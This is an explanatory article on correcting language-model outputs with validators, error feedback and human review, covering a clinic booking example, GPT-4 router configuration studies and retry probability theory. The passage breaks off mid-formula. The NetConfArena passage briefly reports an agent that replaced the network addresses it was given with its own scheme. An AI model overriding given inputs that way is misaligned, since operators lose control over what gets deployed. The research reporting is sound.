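# Correcting language-model outputs with validators, error feedback and expert review

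## The parts of a generate, check and correct loop

A large language model is a program that takes a written instruction, called a prompt, and produces text in reply. People read much of that text, but a good deal of it, such as router settings, database rows, program code and computer-checkable mathematical proofs, now goes straight into other software. Small errors matter there because one missing bracket can keep a program from starting, and a calendar can't schedule an appointment that has no time.

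The usual remedy is a loop in which the model writes an output and an ordinary program checks it. If the check fails, the error message goes back to the model with a request to try again. After a few failures, a person takes over. In *Is Three the Magic Number?*, Kiecker, Reichmann and colleagues (2026) call this loop a core design pattern of software engineering with language models.

The language model in such a loop is the *generator*. It writes the *artefact*, which can be a configuration file, a data record, a program or anything else whose form must follow formal rules. The *validator* is a program that accepts or rejects an artefact by fixed rules, so the same artefact should always get the same verdict. The rules come from a *specification*, a statement of the artefact's requirements that someone has to write beforehand. *Error feedback* is the validator's report on a rejected artefact,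 placed in the next prompt.

### The algorithm

With a limit of N attempts, the loop runs like this:

1. Send the task to the generator and receive an artefact.
2. Run the validator on the artefact.
3. If the validator accepts, return the artefact and stop.
4. If this was attempt N, stop and hand the task to a person, together with the last artefact and its error message.
5. Otherwise write a new prompt from the task, the rejected artefact and the error message, send it to the generator, and go back to step 2 with the new artefact.

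A system could also skip the feedback in step 5 and resend the original prompt in case the next answer is better (*blind resampling*). But the same prompt produces the same reply when the model's randomness is turned off, as Handschuh, Wiegand and Raichle point out in *Hybrid AI Patterns* (2026), a catalogue of ways to combine language models with rule-based programs. In one of their recorded runs, the model drafted a rule without its final full stop. The checker's message was "expected '.'", and the second draft passed every test case.

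The usual limit is three, but programs differ in whether the first call to the model counts toward it. In *Reflection Workflow for Structured Outputs*, a tutorial for the Python library LlamaIndex, the first call counts, so a limit of three allows three calls. In the retry code of *Why Does Structured Output Fail?* (2026), a study of nine models, it does not count, so the same limit allows four.

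Kiecker and colleagues measured the gain from each additional repair, up to ten, in six set-ups for writing code, writing tests and translating code, using three inexpensive models. In five of the six, the third repair raised the share of finished tasks by 3% or less over the second. The exception was a plain chat-style loop that wrote tests for Java programs, which still gained 12.7% at the fourth repair. Three repairs is therefore a reasonable default, though some tasks may need more. Handschuh and colleagues also stop early if the same error message comes back twice in a row.

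Libraries tend to leave the hand-over in step 4 to the developers who use them. The LlamaIndex tutorial's code returns the text "Max retries reached" where the caller expects a record. The toolkit in *Get structured output from agents*, a developer guide from the AI company Anthropic, returns a named error, and the developer decides what to do next.

*MANTRA* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) describes a pipeline that turns procedure manuals into automatic tests for AI agents, with a well-designed hand-over to human reviewers. If a conflict remains after five rounds of repair, a reviewer gets the test, an example of the conflict and the relevant passage of the manual. The program may not overwrite the reviewer's correction without approval. Human review was still the bottleneck. Of the 703 test cases the pipeline generated, 285 reached the final collection, and the team never reviewed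 the remaining conflicts.

### An appointment, right and wrong

In early January 2027, Maria Keller emails a clinic asking to see Dr O'Shea on Thursday 14 January at half past nine. She thinks half an hour will be enough, and she needs a ground-floor room because she uses a wheelchair. The clinic's booking software requires the request as a record in JSON, a plain-text format made of named fields and their values. A *schema*, a formal description of the form a record must take, requires five fields (patient, clinician, date, start and duration) and allows two more (phone number and access needs).

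The generator's first artefact is this:

```json
{
  "patient": "Maria Keller",
  "clinician": "Dr O'Shea",
  "date": "2027-01-14",
  "duration_minutes": 30,
  "access_needs": "ground-floor room"
}
```

The start time is missing, and the validator rejects the record with the message `start: required field missing`. The new prompt repeats the email and the schema, shows the rejected record, quotes the message and asks for the complete record again. The generator returns:

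```json
{
  "patient": "Maria Keller",
  "clinician": "Dr O'Shea",
  "date": "2027-01-14",
  "start": "09:30",
  "duration_minutes": 30,
  "access_needs": "ground-floor room"
}
```

The validator accepts, and the loop ends after two attempts.

The error message identifies where the fault is and what is wrong. *Structured Feedback Improves Repair in an LLM Agent Loop* (2026) similarly recommends stating where the failure occurred, what the validator observed and, if known, what was expected. Messages in working libraries follow this pattern. For example, a message in *retry mechanisms*, from the manual for Instructor, another Python library, names the field `price` and the rule that its value must be greater than 0.

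Now suppose that the generator's first record is complete but gives the date as `2027-01-15`. The validator accepts the record because 15 January 2027 is a real date in the year-month-day format the schema requires. No error message goes back to the generator, the loop stops at step 3, and O'Shea's calendar shows Keller on the Friday.

An output can satisfy a schema and still be wrong. In *The Constraint Tax*, Ray (2026) measured how often this happened when a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, turned 200 meeting requests into calendar entries. The first test used *constrained decoding*, which blocks during generation every token (a word or piece of a word) that would break the schema. All 200 entries satisfied the schema, but 104 were wrong, nearly always in the duration. For example, one request was for 30 minutes with someone named Leo, and the entry had the right date, time, attendee and topic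 but a duration of 180 minutes. Without constrained decoding, when the prompt only asked for JSON, all 200 entries still satisfied the schema and 17 were wrong.

*Validity* means that the validator accepts an artefact, and *faithfulness* means that the artefact agrees with what the user or the source meant. Keller's 14 January and 15 January records are both valid, but only the 14 January record is faithful, so accepting the 15 January record is a *false acceptance*. The *validity gap* is the share of artefacts that the validator accepts although they are not faithful. In Ray's test, it was 52% with constrained decoding and 8.5% without.

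Shapiro, Al-Khatib and colleagues (2026), in *Schema-Validated LLM Workflows*, make the same distinction, using the terms structural validity and task-specific correctness. In their test of an old, cheap model, 1,194 records drawn from invoices and complaints passed schema validation, but an automatic scorer flagged 642 of them as differing somewhere from the right answer. People had not yet confirmed those flags, so 642 is the number of records with suspected errors.

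A *false rejection* occurs when a checker rejects a correct artefact. If the clinic's schema allowed only letters, spaces and full stops in names, it would reject `Dr O'Shea` because of the apostrophe. The loop would then make the output worse, because the error message would push the generator towards the incorrect `Dr OShea`, which the validator would accept.

*Hallucination* is content that neither the source nor the world supports, such as a phone number in Keller's record when no such number exists. A related problem is detail that may well be true but is not in the source. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (Singh, Khurdula and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a record that says "American country music artist" when the text supports only "country music artist". Every schema checker passes it. GPT-5.4, the top-ranked model in the benchmark, produced records that satisfied the schema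 99.3% of the time, but 79.8% of the individual values matched the reference exactly. Part of that difference comes from strict marking, which counts "United States" as an error where the reference has "American".

*Omission* is required content that the artefact lacks. The missing start time was an omission, and the validator caught it because the schema requires that field. If the wheelchair request is missing, the record still passes, because most patients have no access needs and the schema has to make the field for them optional.

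Requiring more fields does not solve the problem. If the schema required a phone number, the generator would get the error `phone: required field missing` for an email that contains no phone number, and an invented number would pass validation as easily as a real one. Anthropic advises developers to make a field optional when the information may be unavailable. The stated purpose is to avoid validation errors, but making the field optional also removes a pressure to invent a value.

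### The ladder of checks

A schema checker is one of many kinds of validator. The table lists the main kinds, the errors each can find in the clinic's case, and the specification each needs.

| Check | What it can detect | Specification it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Parsing | A missing bracket, a sentence of prose around the record | The grammar of the format |
| Schema and types | A missing required field, text in place of a number, a date in the wrong form | A schema |
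| Cross-references and domain rules | A clinician who is not on the staff list, a time outside opening hours | Reference data, and rules in code |
| Execution and tests | A booking that crashes the calendar or lands on an occupied slot | A test system, inputs and expected results |
| Model checking and proof | Any sequence of bookings and cancellations that gives one clinician two patients at once | A formal model of the booking system and a precise statement of the property |
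| Expert reading | The wrong day, the invented phone number, the lost wheelchair request | The email, and knowledge of what patient and clinic want |

According to *What is a schema?*, JSON Schema's own guide, a schema cannot express some relations between values because it cannot contain arbitrary code, so a complex format will probably also need a check written in a general-purpose programming language.

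Such rules can let a validator check part of faithfulness. If the record must also include the weekday that the patient named, a few lines of code will find that `Thursday` contradicts `2027-01-15`. The error still gets through if the generator also changes the weekday to `Friday`. Handschuh and colleagues go further by requiring their model to quote the passage behind each value, and a program checks that the quote occurs word for word in the source. An invented phone number fails because the source has no passage to quote for it. The check requires no quote for something the record leaves out, such as a wheelchair, so it does far more against hallucination than against omission.

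Running the artefact tests its behaviour. Shapiro and colleagues judge a database query by executing it and comparing its result with a reference query's, so two differently worded queries can both count as right. A test suite covers only the cases its writers thought of, and *Structured Feedback Improves Repair in an LLM Agent Loop* notes that feedback therefore cannot help with a fault that the visible tests miss.

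A model checker explores the states that a formal model of a system can reach, and a proof checker verifies each step of a formal proof. Both can cover cases that nobody listed, but they check only against the formal statement, which may not match what the user meant. Anand and colleagues address this risk because a language model writes their specifications. It writes checks for an agent's actions from a passage of the manual and, separately, a formal model of the same passage. An SMT solver, which determines whether a set of logical constraints can all hold at once, then searches for sequences of actions on which the checks and the formal model disagree.

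The search covers sequences of up to 16 actions, so it misses any conflict that only appears in a longer sequence. It also cannot detect a misreading shared by both versions, because the versions would not conflict. The team checked every test case that had passed automatically for shared misreadings and found none.

The remaining kind of failure is the one Handschuh and colleagues list as "plausible but wrong", which nobody can detect from the reply alone. The 15 January date is an example. An expert can catch it without a written specification but needs to see the email, because a reviewer who sees only the finished record has little more to go on than the schema checker had.

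### Validators, judges and self-criticism

In *self-criticism*, the generator reviews its own artefact, which saves writing a specification. Handschuh and colleagues cite two results from 2024 that are evidence against relying on it. Huang and colleagues found that models became less accurate when they corrected themselves without an outside signal, and that earlier reports of success had depended on a signal for when to stop. Kambhampati and colleagues fed back messages from a sound validator and raised the share of executable plans from about 12% to 82% in one planning domain. Models have improved a great deal since, so the size of the difference may have changed. The underlying reason still applies, because a validator's message can contain something the generator got wrong or did not know, while a model reviewing its own work draws on the same knowledge it used to produce it.

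An *LLM judge* is a second language model that grades the artefact. It can check the record against Keller's email and detect the wrong day, which no schema checker can do. But it applies no fixed rules and may grade the same record differently on another run. Instructor's *Validation and Reasking* offers developers checks in code and checks by a language model through one interface. This is convenient, but it obscures the fact that the judge's error message is itself model output and can be wrong like any other.

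Anand and colleagues consider judges unreliable on strict ordering rules and forbidden actions in long sequences. They use one only to propose a repair when the solver finds a conflict. The solver then searches the repaired version again.

### The loop as a library feature

Developers no longer have to build this loop themselves. In Spring AI, a Java library, calling `validateSchema()` turns it on. According to Spring's *Schema Validation & Self-Correction*, the library checks the model's reply against the schema. If the check fails, the library adds the error message to the prompt and calls the model again, up to three attempts by default. Anthropic's agent toolkit includes the same check for developers who supply a schema. Pydantic's agent library limits the number of retries for a final answer, and each retry requires another request to the model. The availability of these features doesn't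 show how many deployed systems use the loop, which is off by default in Spring AI.

*Self-Correcting Structured Output in Spring AI 2.0* (Tzolov, 2026) announced the feature in June, together with an option for constrained decoding, and recommends using both where software cannot tolerate a malformed record. Model providers often support only part of the schema language, so constrained decoding can let through errors that the validator then catches. The announcement's example asks for a random actor's films, returned as a record with one name and a list of titles. Neither feature would reject a film that Tom Hanks never made, because its title would still fit the record.

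## Case study: router configurations corrected message by message

A router forwards traffic between computer networks. Its configuration is a text file of commands that determines, among other things, which neighbouring routers it exchanges routes with and which routes it passes on. Engineers traditionally write these files by hand, and a small mistake can take a network down. In February and March 2023, Mondal, Tang and colleagues at the University of California, Los Angeles, and Microsoft tested whether OpenAI's GPT-4 could write router configurations. In *What do LLMs need to Synthesize Correct Router Configurations?* (2023), they report that GPT-4 alone made "simple errors that an operator would be fired for making". With several validators and a person correcting it, GPT-4 completed both of their tasks. These were to translate a configuration from Cisco's language into Juniper's and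 to configure a small network so that it carries no traffic between internet providers.

### A fast loop inside a slow one

The fast loop is the usual cycle of draft, check and new draft, with a script that turns each validator report into a prompt. In the slow loop, a person reviews the draft once the validators accept it or too many rounds have failed. If the draft is still wrong, the person writes a correction prompt and the fast loop starts again.

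Mondal and colleagues call the script a *humanizer*. Reports from network tools are often cryptic, so the humanizer copies the names and numbers from the report into a stock English sentence, with a different sentence for each class of error.

Batfish, a program that analyses router configurations, first checks the syntax by looking for commands it can't parse. In the provider task, a script then checks the topology: whether each router has the right addresses, neighbours and attached networks. The last check is of the configuration's behaviour, meaning which routes it accepts, changes or refuses. This order matters because an unreadable line or a missing component can hide a difference in behaviour.

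GPT-4 sometimes introduced syntax errors while correcting a configuration's behaviour, and sometimes brought back errors it had already fixed, so every new draft had to go through the checks again. The design did not guarantee that this process would end. Convergence theorems address whether such a process terminates.

### From Cisco to Juniper

A translated configuration must do whatever the original did, so the original serves as the specification. Campion, a program that compares two router configurations, could therefore check the translation's behaviour without anyone writing down requirements. The Cisco file was a short example from Batfish's collection, and the opening prompt asked for an equivalent Juniper configuration.

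The humanizer distinguished four classes of error. In the table, a *route map* is an ordered list of rules that filter or change routes, and a *prefix* is a block of addresses.

| Class of error | Sample prompt, shortened | Automated prompts fixed | A person had to help with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Syntax error | The line with `our-networks 1.2.3.0/24-32` contains a syntax error | A missing network number, an invalid prefix list | – |
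| Structural mismatch | The original has an import route map for neighbour 2.3.4.5, the translation has none | A missing or extra routing policy | – |
| Attribute difference | The link cost of Loopback0 is 1 in the original, 0 in the translation | A wrong link cost, a wrong interface setting | – |
| Policy behaviour difference | For prefix 1.2.3.0/25, the policy `to_provider` accepts in the original and rejects in the translation | A wrong route-preference value | Matching the wrong prefix lengths, passing on the wrong routes |

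Both of the persistent errors were differences in behaviour, which are also the hardest errors to describe because two policies may treat a large set of routes differently. The humanizer gave only one example from that set.

In one of these cases, the Juniper file passed on routes that the Cisco file held back. The automated prompt described the symptom but not the remedy, and GPT-4 usually changed nothing in response. It succeeded when a person asked it to add the condition "from bgp" to the routing policies (BGP, the Border Gateway Protocol, is how separate networks exchange routes).

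The other case began with an omission. The Cisco file had a list of prefixes named `our-networks`, with this entry:

`permit 1.2.3.0/24 ge 24`

The prefix 1.2.3.0/24 covers the 256 addresses that share their first 24 bits. A longer prefix such as 1.2.3.0/25 covers only part of that block. The ending `ge 24` ("greater than or equal to 24") makes the line match the longer prefixes too. Juniper's prefix lists have no equivalent, although other Juniper commands can do the same. GPT-4 usually left the condition out, which produced valid Juniper that matched fewer routes than the original.

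Campion detected the difference. When prompted to fix it, GPT-4 sometimes wrote `1.2.3.0/24-32`, which gives the right range in a notation that Juniper does not support. This replaced the omission with a syntax error, so the draft went back to the first check. Mondal and colleagues report in their preprint that GPT-4 eventually found a correct translation, but they list the prefix-length difference among the errors that automated prompts failed to fix, so a person probably had to step in.

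The loop could detect this omission only because it had the original Cisco configuration to compare against. The clinic's schema provided no such reference for Maria Keller's wheelchair request. Even with the original available, the team compared only routing and forwarding, so a translation that omitted another feature, such as a time server, would have passed.

### One policy for the network, or one for each router

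The provider task used six routers in a star. The central router, R1, connected to a customer and to the other five routers, each of which led to a different internet provider. Every provider had to be able to reach the customer, but no provider was allowed to reach another through this network. Engineers call this a *no-transit* policy.

Mondal and colleagues first gave GPT-4 the policy for the whole network. GPT-4 proposed two inventive strategies, but neither draft was correct. They then gave it the kind of feedback that a whole-network verifier produces, an example of a packet that violates the policy, but GPT-4 kept switching between incorrect strategies.

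A packet that gets from one provider to another shows that the network is misconfigured, but not which router or rule is at fault, and changes in several places could block it. So the team wrote a separate policy for each router and used a new prompt for each. R1 had to tag every route it received from a provider, using a different tag, called a *community*, for each provider. When announcing routes to a provider, it had to filter out those tagged as coming from the others. Error messages could then be specific, for example that the route map `DROP_COMMUNITY` let through routes tagged 100:1 and should refuse them. Once every router passed its own checks, Batfish simulated the whole network to confirm the overall policy.

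Better feedback may explain only part of this improvement, because the experiment changed the task along with the message. The prompts for single routers gave GPT-4 a working strategy, which it previously had to invent, and a person decided how to divide up the policy.

Local feedback also failed to fix some errors. GPT-4 sometimes placed commands outside the block they belonged in, and Batfish's message gave too little information for it to repair the mistake. GPT-4 also combined conditions incorrectly. R1 had to block a route that carried any one of four tags, but GPT-4 put all four conditions into one rule, which blocks only routes that carry all four. A counterexample from Batfish did not help, so a person had to tell GPT-4 to give each condition its own rule.

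To prevent common mistakes, the team put standing instructions at the start of the chat. For example, GPT-4's usual command for adding a tag erased any tags already on the route, so the team instructed it to always use the keyword `additive`.

### Leverage

To measure how much work the validators saved, Mondal and colleagues define *leverage*:

L = automated prompts / human prompts

One run of the translation took 20 automated prompts and 2 human ones, so the leverage L, the ratio of automated to human prompts, was 10. One run of the no-transit task took 12 automated prompts and 2 human ones, so L was 6. According to the paper, leverage can differ from run to run because GPT-4's output is partly random.

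Leverage is a weak measure of saved labour because a person would not necessarily have written every automated prompt. A loop that uses 40 automated prompts where 20 would do has twice the leverage but saves no more time. The ratio also leaves out the work of writing standing instructions or dividing a policy among routers. The number of minutes an engineer spends per finished configuration would be more informative.

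The loop was also not fully automated, because the team had no access to GPT-4's programming interface and had to paste each generated prompt into ChatGPT by hand. With two small tasks, the study shows that such a loop can produce a configuration that passes all the checks, and it gives a useful record of the messages that failed. It doesn't show how often the loop would succeed. It also doesn't show how much the error messages contributed, because the team never compared them with fresh attempts from the original prompt. Later controlled experiments do make this comparison.

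*Evaluating Agentic Configuration Repair for Computer Networks* (Asadli, Hoffman and colleagues, 2026) provides part of the missing comparison. AI agents repaired broken configurations in 231 scenarios, with and without access to a validator's feedback as they worked. The fix score is the share of affected requirements that a repair restored, and the regression rate is the share that it newly broke.

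| Model | Fix score without feedback | Fix score with feedback | Regressions without feedback | Regressions with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 45.2% | 40.8% | 4.4% | 1.3% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 18.6% | 20.0% | 5.6% | 2.9% |

Feedback made both models safer but did not reliably improve their repairs. Asadli and colleagues suggest that the extra checks made GPT-5 mini edit more conservatively. The agents without feedback could still revise their work over several steps, so the study does not compare feedback with blind resampling.

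### When the request has two meanings

All of these checks depend on a specification that matches what the operator wants. Wang, Scazzariello and colleagues (2023), in *Making Network Configuration Human Friendly*, had GPT-4 translate English requirements into a formal specification. They knew of no technique that could check this translation, so the operator had to review it. In one test, one requirement was that switch s1 must reach host h2 through switch s2, but another was that s2 must not reach h2. GPT-4 translated the requirements without reporting the contradiction.

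A request can also be consistent but incomplete. Mondal, Bjørner and colleagues (2025) argue in *Tackling Ambiguity in User Intent for LLM-based Network Configuration Synthesis* that even a model that writes perfect configurations cannot determine what the user left unsaid. Their example is adding a new rule to an existing route map. Routers apply the first rule that matches, so the new rule's position can change which rule applies.

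In the example, the existing list refuses all routes that originate in network 32. The user wants to accept certain routes tagged 300:3 and set their metric, a preference value, to 55. Some routes from network 32 also carry the tag. The router accepts these routes if the new rule is at the top of the list and refuses them if it is at the bottom. Both files are valid and contain the rule the user asked for.

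Their prototype, Clarify, resolves this by asking the user. GPT-4 writes the new rule on its own, along with a formal version of the request for the user to check. Batfish then searches for a route that the two possible files would treat differently. Clarify shows the user this route with both outcomes, and the user picks one. With many overlapping rules, a binary search could find the right position, since each answer rules out half of the remaining places. A hundred overlapping rules would take at most seven questions. So far the prototype can only put the new rule at the top or bottom of the list.

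Overlaps are common in real networks. The team examined 237 access-control lists (rules about which traffic may pass) from a large cloud provider's network. In 69 of them, at least one pair of rules matched the same traffic but treated it differently. On a university campus with 11,088 such lists, about 18.6% had conflicts even after the team excluded pairs in which one rule was a special case of the other.

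When Clarify was tested on three routers in an invented network, GPT-4 wrote every rule correctly the first time. The validators had nothing to correct, so the leverage was zero by the 2023 definition. The user still answered 17 questions, five for one router and six for each of the other two. The team calls the work "only a toy demonstration", but it suggests that once the drafts are good, human effort goes into answering questions.

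### What newer systems still leave out

First drafts have improved since 2023. In *An Experimental Study on the Functional Correctness of Network Device Configurations*, Politis (2026) gave three free chatbots one prompt and a diagram of a six-router network, with no feedback. ChatGPT, running GPT-5.3, configured all six routers correctly. Gemini 3 Flash omitted the commands that pass routes learned from the other half of the network to the inner routers, so four of the six routers each lacked four of the six routes they needed. One prompt and one network are too few to rank the models, but Gemini's error was again an omission.

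Correcting the syntax doesn't remove such errors. Lin, Zhou and Yu (2025), in *An LLM-based Agentic Framework for Accessible Network Control*, ran 13 requests three times each through a loop with GPT-4o and a syntax checker. Only a third of the first drafts were valid, and the loop corrected 87.5% of the syntax errors within five rounds. Human experts then judged 77% of the verified configurations fit to deploy. The remaining faults included inconsistent addresses, devices with no configuration and missing "deny" rules. A missing deny rule can let through traffic that the user wanted to block, but a syntax checker doesn't detect the omission because the list is still valid without the rule.

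Tests on a running network catch more, but they also have gaps. In *NetConfArena* (Liu, Xie and colleagues, 2026), agents configured emulated routers, ran diagnostic commands and read the results. The best agent, built on DeepSeek-V4-Pro, passed all the tests in 85.2% of 480 tasks. In one failed run, an agent replaced the addresses it had been given with a tidy scheme of its own. The tests caught that, but they check for unwanted behaviour only where the task explicitly forbids it, so a configuration that leaks routes in a way the task doesn't mention could pass.

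Masood and Nofal (2026), in *Can You Check That?*, check for invented and missing content directly. Their 49-line program tests whether every location and address block in a formal specification also appears in the English request, and whether the number of rules roughly matches the number of requirements. It needs no reference answer. With this check, 5.6% of the specifications their system accepted from small models were still wrong. The check misses a specification that swaps the destinations of two cities, because every name still appears in the request and the number of rules is still right.

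## Theory: what retrying against an imperfect validator can guarantee

If a loop retries often enough, the validator will nearly always accept something in the end. Whether the accepted artefact is correct is a different question, and most of the answer depends on three numbers:

- p, the chance that a single attempt is correct
- f, the share of correct outputs that the validator rejects
- m, the share of wrong outputs that the validator accepts

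"Correct" here means faithful to what the user wanted, so m includes wrong outputs that pass because of a gap in the specification or a bug in the validator.

### One task, many attempts

An attempt can pass in two ways. Either it is correct and the validator accepts it, which has probability p(1 − f), or it is wrong and the validator accepts it anyway, which has probability (1 − p)m. The chance of acceptance per attempt is the sum:

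a = p(1 − f) + (1 − p)m

If the attempts are independent, all k of them fail with probability (1 − a)^k. The *yield*, the chance that the loop returns anything within k attempts, is therefore

yield = 1 − (1 − a)^k

and the share of accepted outputs that are correct is

correct share = p(1 − f) / a

The last formula does not include k, the number of attempts. Each attempt at a given task is a new draw with the same odds, so an output that passes on the ninth attempt is as likely to be correct as one that passes on the first. Retrying therefore raises the yield towards 100% but does not change the correct share. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, proves that the chance of returning a correct output is the yield multiplied by the correct share, so it cannot exceed the correct share, whatever the number of attempts.

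Before the check, the odds that an output is correct are p to 1 − p. Acceptance multiplies these odds by (1 − f)/m, where f is the fraction of correct outputs the validator rejects and m is the fraction of wrong outputs it accepts. A validator that accepts every correct output and a tenth of the wrong ones multiplies the odds by ten. Even odds become 10 to 1, but odds of 1 to 19 become 10 to 19, so the accepted output is still more likely to be wrong than right.

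Some tasks have no correct output, such as filling in a required phone number from an email that contains none. Then p is zero and everything the validator accepts is wrong. With m = 0.1, the validator accepts a wrong output within ten attempts 65% of the time.

False rejections lower both the yield and the correct share, and do the most damage when there are few attempts. Iyengar studied an AI agent that repaired software, with a language model scoring its patches. With one attempt per problem and no check, the agent solved 32.5% of the problems. Discarding every patch that scored below 0.5 reduced this to 25.1%, because some correct patches scored too low and there was no second attempt to replace them. More attempts can't help if the validator rejects every correct answer to a task, as with the banned apostrophe in `Dr O'Shea`. In that case f is 1, and only wrong records can pass.

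Independence is a fair assumption for blind resampling but not for error feedback, where each attempt builds on the last. Feedback may raise p, but it may also raise m if the generator repairs only the faults that the validator can detect.

### Easy tasks finish first

Real workloads mix easy and hard tasks, which makes the correct share change with the number of attempts. Suppose there are 2,000 tasks, half easy (p = 0.5) and half hard (p = 0.05), and the validator has f = 0 and m = 0.1. The loop stops retrying a task once the validator accepts an output.

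| Attempt | Easy tasks accepted at this attempt | Hard tasks accepted at this attempt | Correct share at this attempt | Yield so far | Correct share so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 550 | 145 | 79% | 35% | 79% |
| 2 | 248 | 124 | 72% | 53% | 77% |
| 3 | 111 | 106 | 63% | 64% | 74% |
| 5 | 23 | 77 | 47% | 76% | 71% |
| 10 | fewer than 1 | 35 | 35% | 90% | 66% |

At every attempt, the correct share is 91% for easy tasks and 34% for hard ones. The overall share falls because easy tasks soon leave the loop and almost all later acceptances come from hard tasks. With unlimited attempts, it would fall to 63%.

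Ten attempts still produce far more correct outputs than one (1,182 instead of 550), but the number of accepted wrong outputs grows faster, from 145 to 609. A developer who watches only the yield sees it rise from 35% to 90% and can't see the increase in wrong outputs.

Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mining or Synthesis?*, found the same pattern in mathematics. Human experts re-marked solutions that an automatic checker had accepted. On problems where the model needed two attempts to get a solution accepted, 28% of the accepted solutions were wrong. The figure was 35% where it needed three or four attempts and 49% where it needed five to eight. Rao and colleagues blame lucky guesses, in which faulty reasoning happens to end at the expected answer. Two LLM judges also flagged a larger share of solutions as the number of attempts rose, but at most about half as many as the experts did.

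They also prove a version of the result that doesn't assume two distinct groups. Every failure is evidence that the task is hard for this generator, so the more failures that precede an acceptance, the more likely it is to be false. The attempt number is therefore a warning sign that requires no extra work to obtain. A team that can't review everything could start with the outputs that took the most attempts to pass.

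Unequal difficulty also means that retrying yields fewer correct answers than the average solve rate suggests. In data that Iyengar analysed, Llama-3-8B-Instruct solved a set of maths problems 27% of the time on average. If all the problems were equally hard, ten attempts would include at least one correct answer 96% of the time. Using the measured solve rates for each problem, the figure is 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems.

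### What a wrong answer costs

*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, November 2024) showed why a cheap, weak model often fails to match an expensive one by retrying until its answer passes, an approach many researchers at the time hoped would work. The study used two collections of short Python exercises, HumanEval and MBPP. The exercises' original unit tests served as the validator, and much larger extended test suites determined whether the answers were correct.

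For some of the weaker models, the share of accepted answers that were correct was lower than the accuracy of a single attempt by GPT-4o, then one of the strongest models, so they could not catch up even with unlimited attempts. The argument doesn't depend on which models are compared, only on the validator sometimes accepting wrong answers.

Stroebl and colleagues found that a larger share of the weaker models' accepted programs were wrong. Yet Iyengar found that m is higher for stronger models: the original HumanEval tests passed 1.5% of the wrong programs by Vicuna-7B, a small early model, and 31% of those by GPT-4o. These findings are consistent because a strong model makes fewer mistakes, even though its mistakes are probably subtler and a larger share of them pass the tests. Since m depends on the generator as well as the validator, a team that switches to a new generator has to measure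 it again.

Stroebl and colleagues then added a penalty for false acceptances. A correct program earned 1 point, a wrong program that passed lost a set number of points, and returning no program scored 0. Computing time did not affect the score. With a four-point penalty, the best limit on attempts was five or fewer for all four models in the comparison. With a high enough penalty, the best limit was zero. With low penalties, it varied more and was much higher for some models, such as the Code Llama family.

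The 2,000-task example follows the same pattern. The first attempt gives 550 correct outputs and 145 wrong ones, so it is worthwhile only if a wrong output does less than 3.8 times as much harm as a correct one does good. This break-even ratio falls to 2.6 for the second attempt, 1.7 for the third, 1.2 for the fourth and 0.9 for the fifth. The loop should therefore stop after four attempts if the harm equals the good, and after two if the harm is twice as large. If the harm is four times as large, the loop shouldn't run without review.

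These calculations give an unfinished task a value of zero. In many loops, a person then finishes the task correctly, which is worth more than zero, so the loop should stop even earlier than calculated.

A better validator raises the highest success rate that retrying can reach, but running the same validator twice does not. Asking an LLM judge again can help, but only if its mistakes vary between calls. In Iyengar's analysis, a third of the wrong answers to one set of maths problems were accepted by at least six of eight judges. Taking the majority verdict of nine judge calls instead of using one changed the final success rate by between −0.3 and +0.1 percentage points. On a set of hard science questions, where the judges' mistakes overlapped less, nine calls added between 1.2 and 4.8 points.

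A developer can estimate p, f and m by labelling a small sample of outputs by hand. Iyengar used such samples to decide how many attempts to make, which models to use and how much checking to do. On new tasks, the resulting plans came within 0.8 points of the best plan in hindsight. Every fixed rule in the comparison, such as always using the strongest model, lost at least 2.5 points in at least one case.

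### The 4/δ theorem

So far the loop has had a limit on attempts. Without one, it might never finish, which was a risk in Mondal and colleagues' router loop. *The 4/δ Bound* (Dantas, Cordeiro and colleagues, December 2025) proves that a loop of this general kind finishes under certain assumptions.

Their loop produces formally verified programs in four stages. The generator writes the code, a compiler checks it, the system finds the loop invariants the proof needs (statements that stay true each time a program loop repeats), and an SMT solver attempts the proof. In each iteration, the artefact passes its current stage with probability δ. Otherwise, the system retries that stage.

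The proof is short. If each try succeeds with probability δ, the average wait for a success is 1/δ tries. Four stages in a row take four such waits. If the chance of passing is at least δ at every stage, then

expected iterations ≤ 4/δ

The loop takes at most 8 iterations on average when δ = 0.5, and at most about 13 when δ = 0.3. It finishes with probability 1.

An average makes a poor time limit because many runs take longer. The chance of needing more than k iterations is the chance of getting three or fewer successes in k tries. With δ = 0.5, about 1 run in 94 needs more than 16. The paper's simpler bound, a constant times (1 − δ)^k, is wrong, since it puts this chance at no more than about 1 in 8,000. In the paper's own simulation, 17 iterations were needed to cover 99% of runs, which agrees with the exact calculation.

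All 90,000 trials in the simulation finished, but they were random draws from the same probability model that the theorem assumes, not runs of a language model. They confirm the arithmetic but don't show whether real loops behave this way. Dantas and colleagues list tests with real models as future work.

Real loops break the assumptions in at least two ways. First, the theorem doesn't allow an artefact to go backwards. GPT-4's router configurations sometimes did, when a repair introduced a new syntax error. Going backwards is expensive:

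| Effect of a failed attempt | Expected iterations, δ = 0.5 | Expected iterations, δ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat the same stage, as the theorem assumes | 8 | 13 |
| Go back one stage | 20 | 115 |
| Go back to the first stage | 30 | 175 |

The loop still finishes with probability 1 in all three cases, but 4/δ is no longer a bound on the average.

Second, δ has to hold for every task and every attempt, not just on average. If half the tasks have δ = 0.9 and half have δ = 0.1, the average δ is 0.5, which would give an average of 8 iterations, but the true average is 22. And if the generator can't fix some error at all, δ is zero and the theorem doesn't apply. GPT-4 came close to this with the router errors that only a person's prompt could fix. Dantas and colleagues acknowledge that a constant δ is a simplification and suggest monitoring it during operation.

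Even when the assumptions hold, the theorem guarantees acceptance, not faithfulness. Its final state, "Verified", means only that the solver accepted the proof. δ counts every pass, including false acceptances, so a validator that falsely accepts more outputs gives a better bound. If the validator accepted everything, δ would be 1 and the loop would finish in four iterations.

### Stopping with a limit on errors

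To guarantee anything about correctness, a loop needs data about correctness. Hegazy, Jordan and Dieuleveut (2026), in *Valid Stopping in Adaptive Generator-Verifier Loops*, published in October 2026, use past runs in which someone has labelled every proposal as correct or wrong. From these they construct a rule for when to accept a new proposal. The user chooses an error level α, and the rule ensures that

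E[wrong accepted outputs / all accepted outputs] ≤ α

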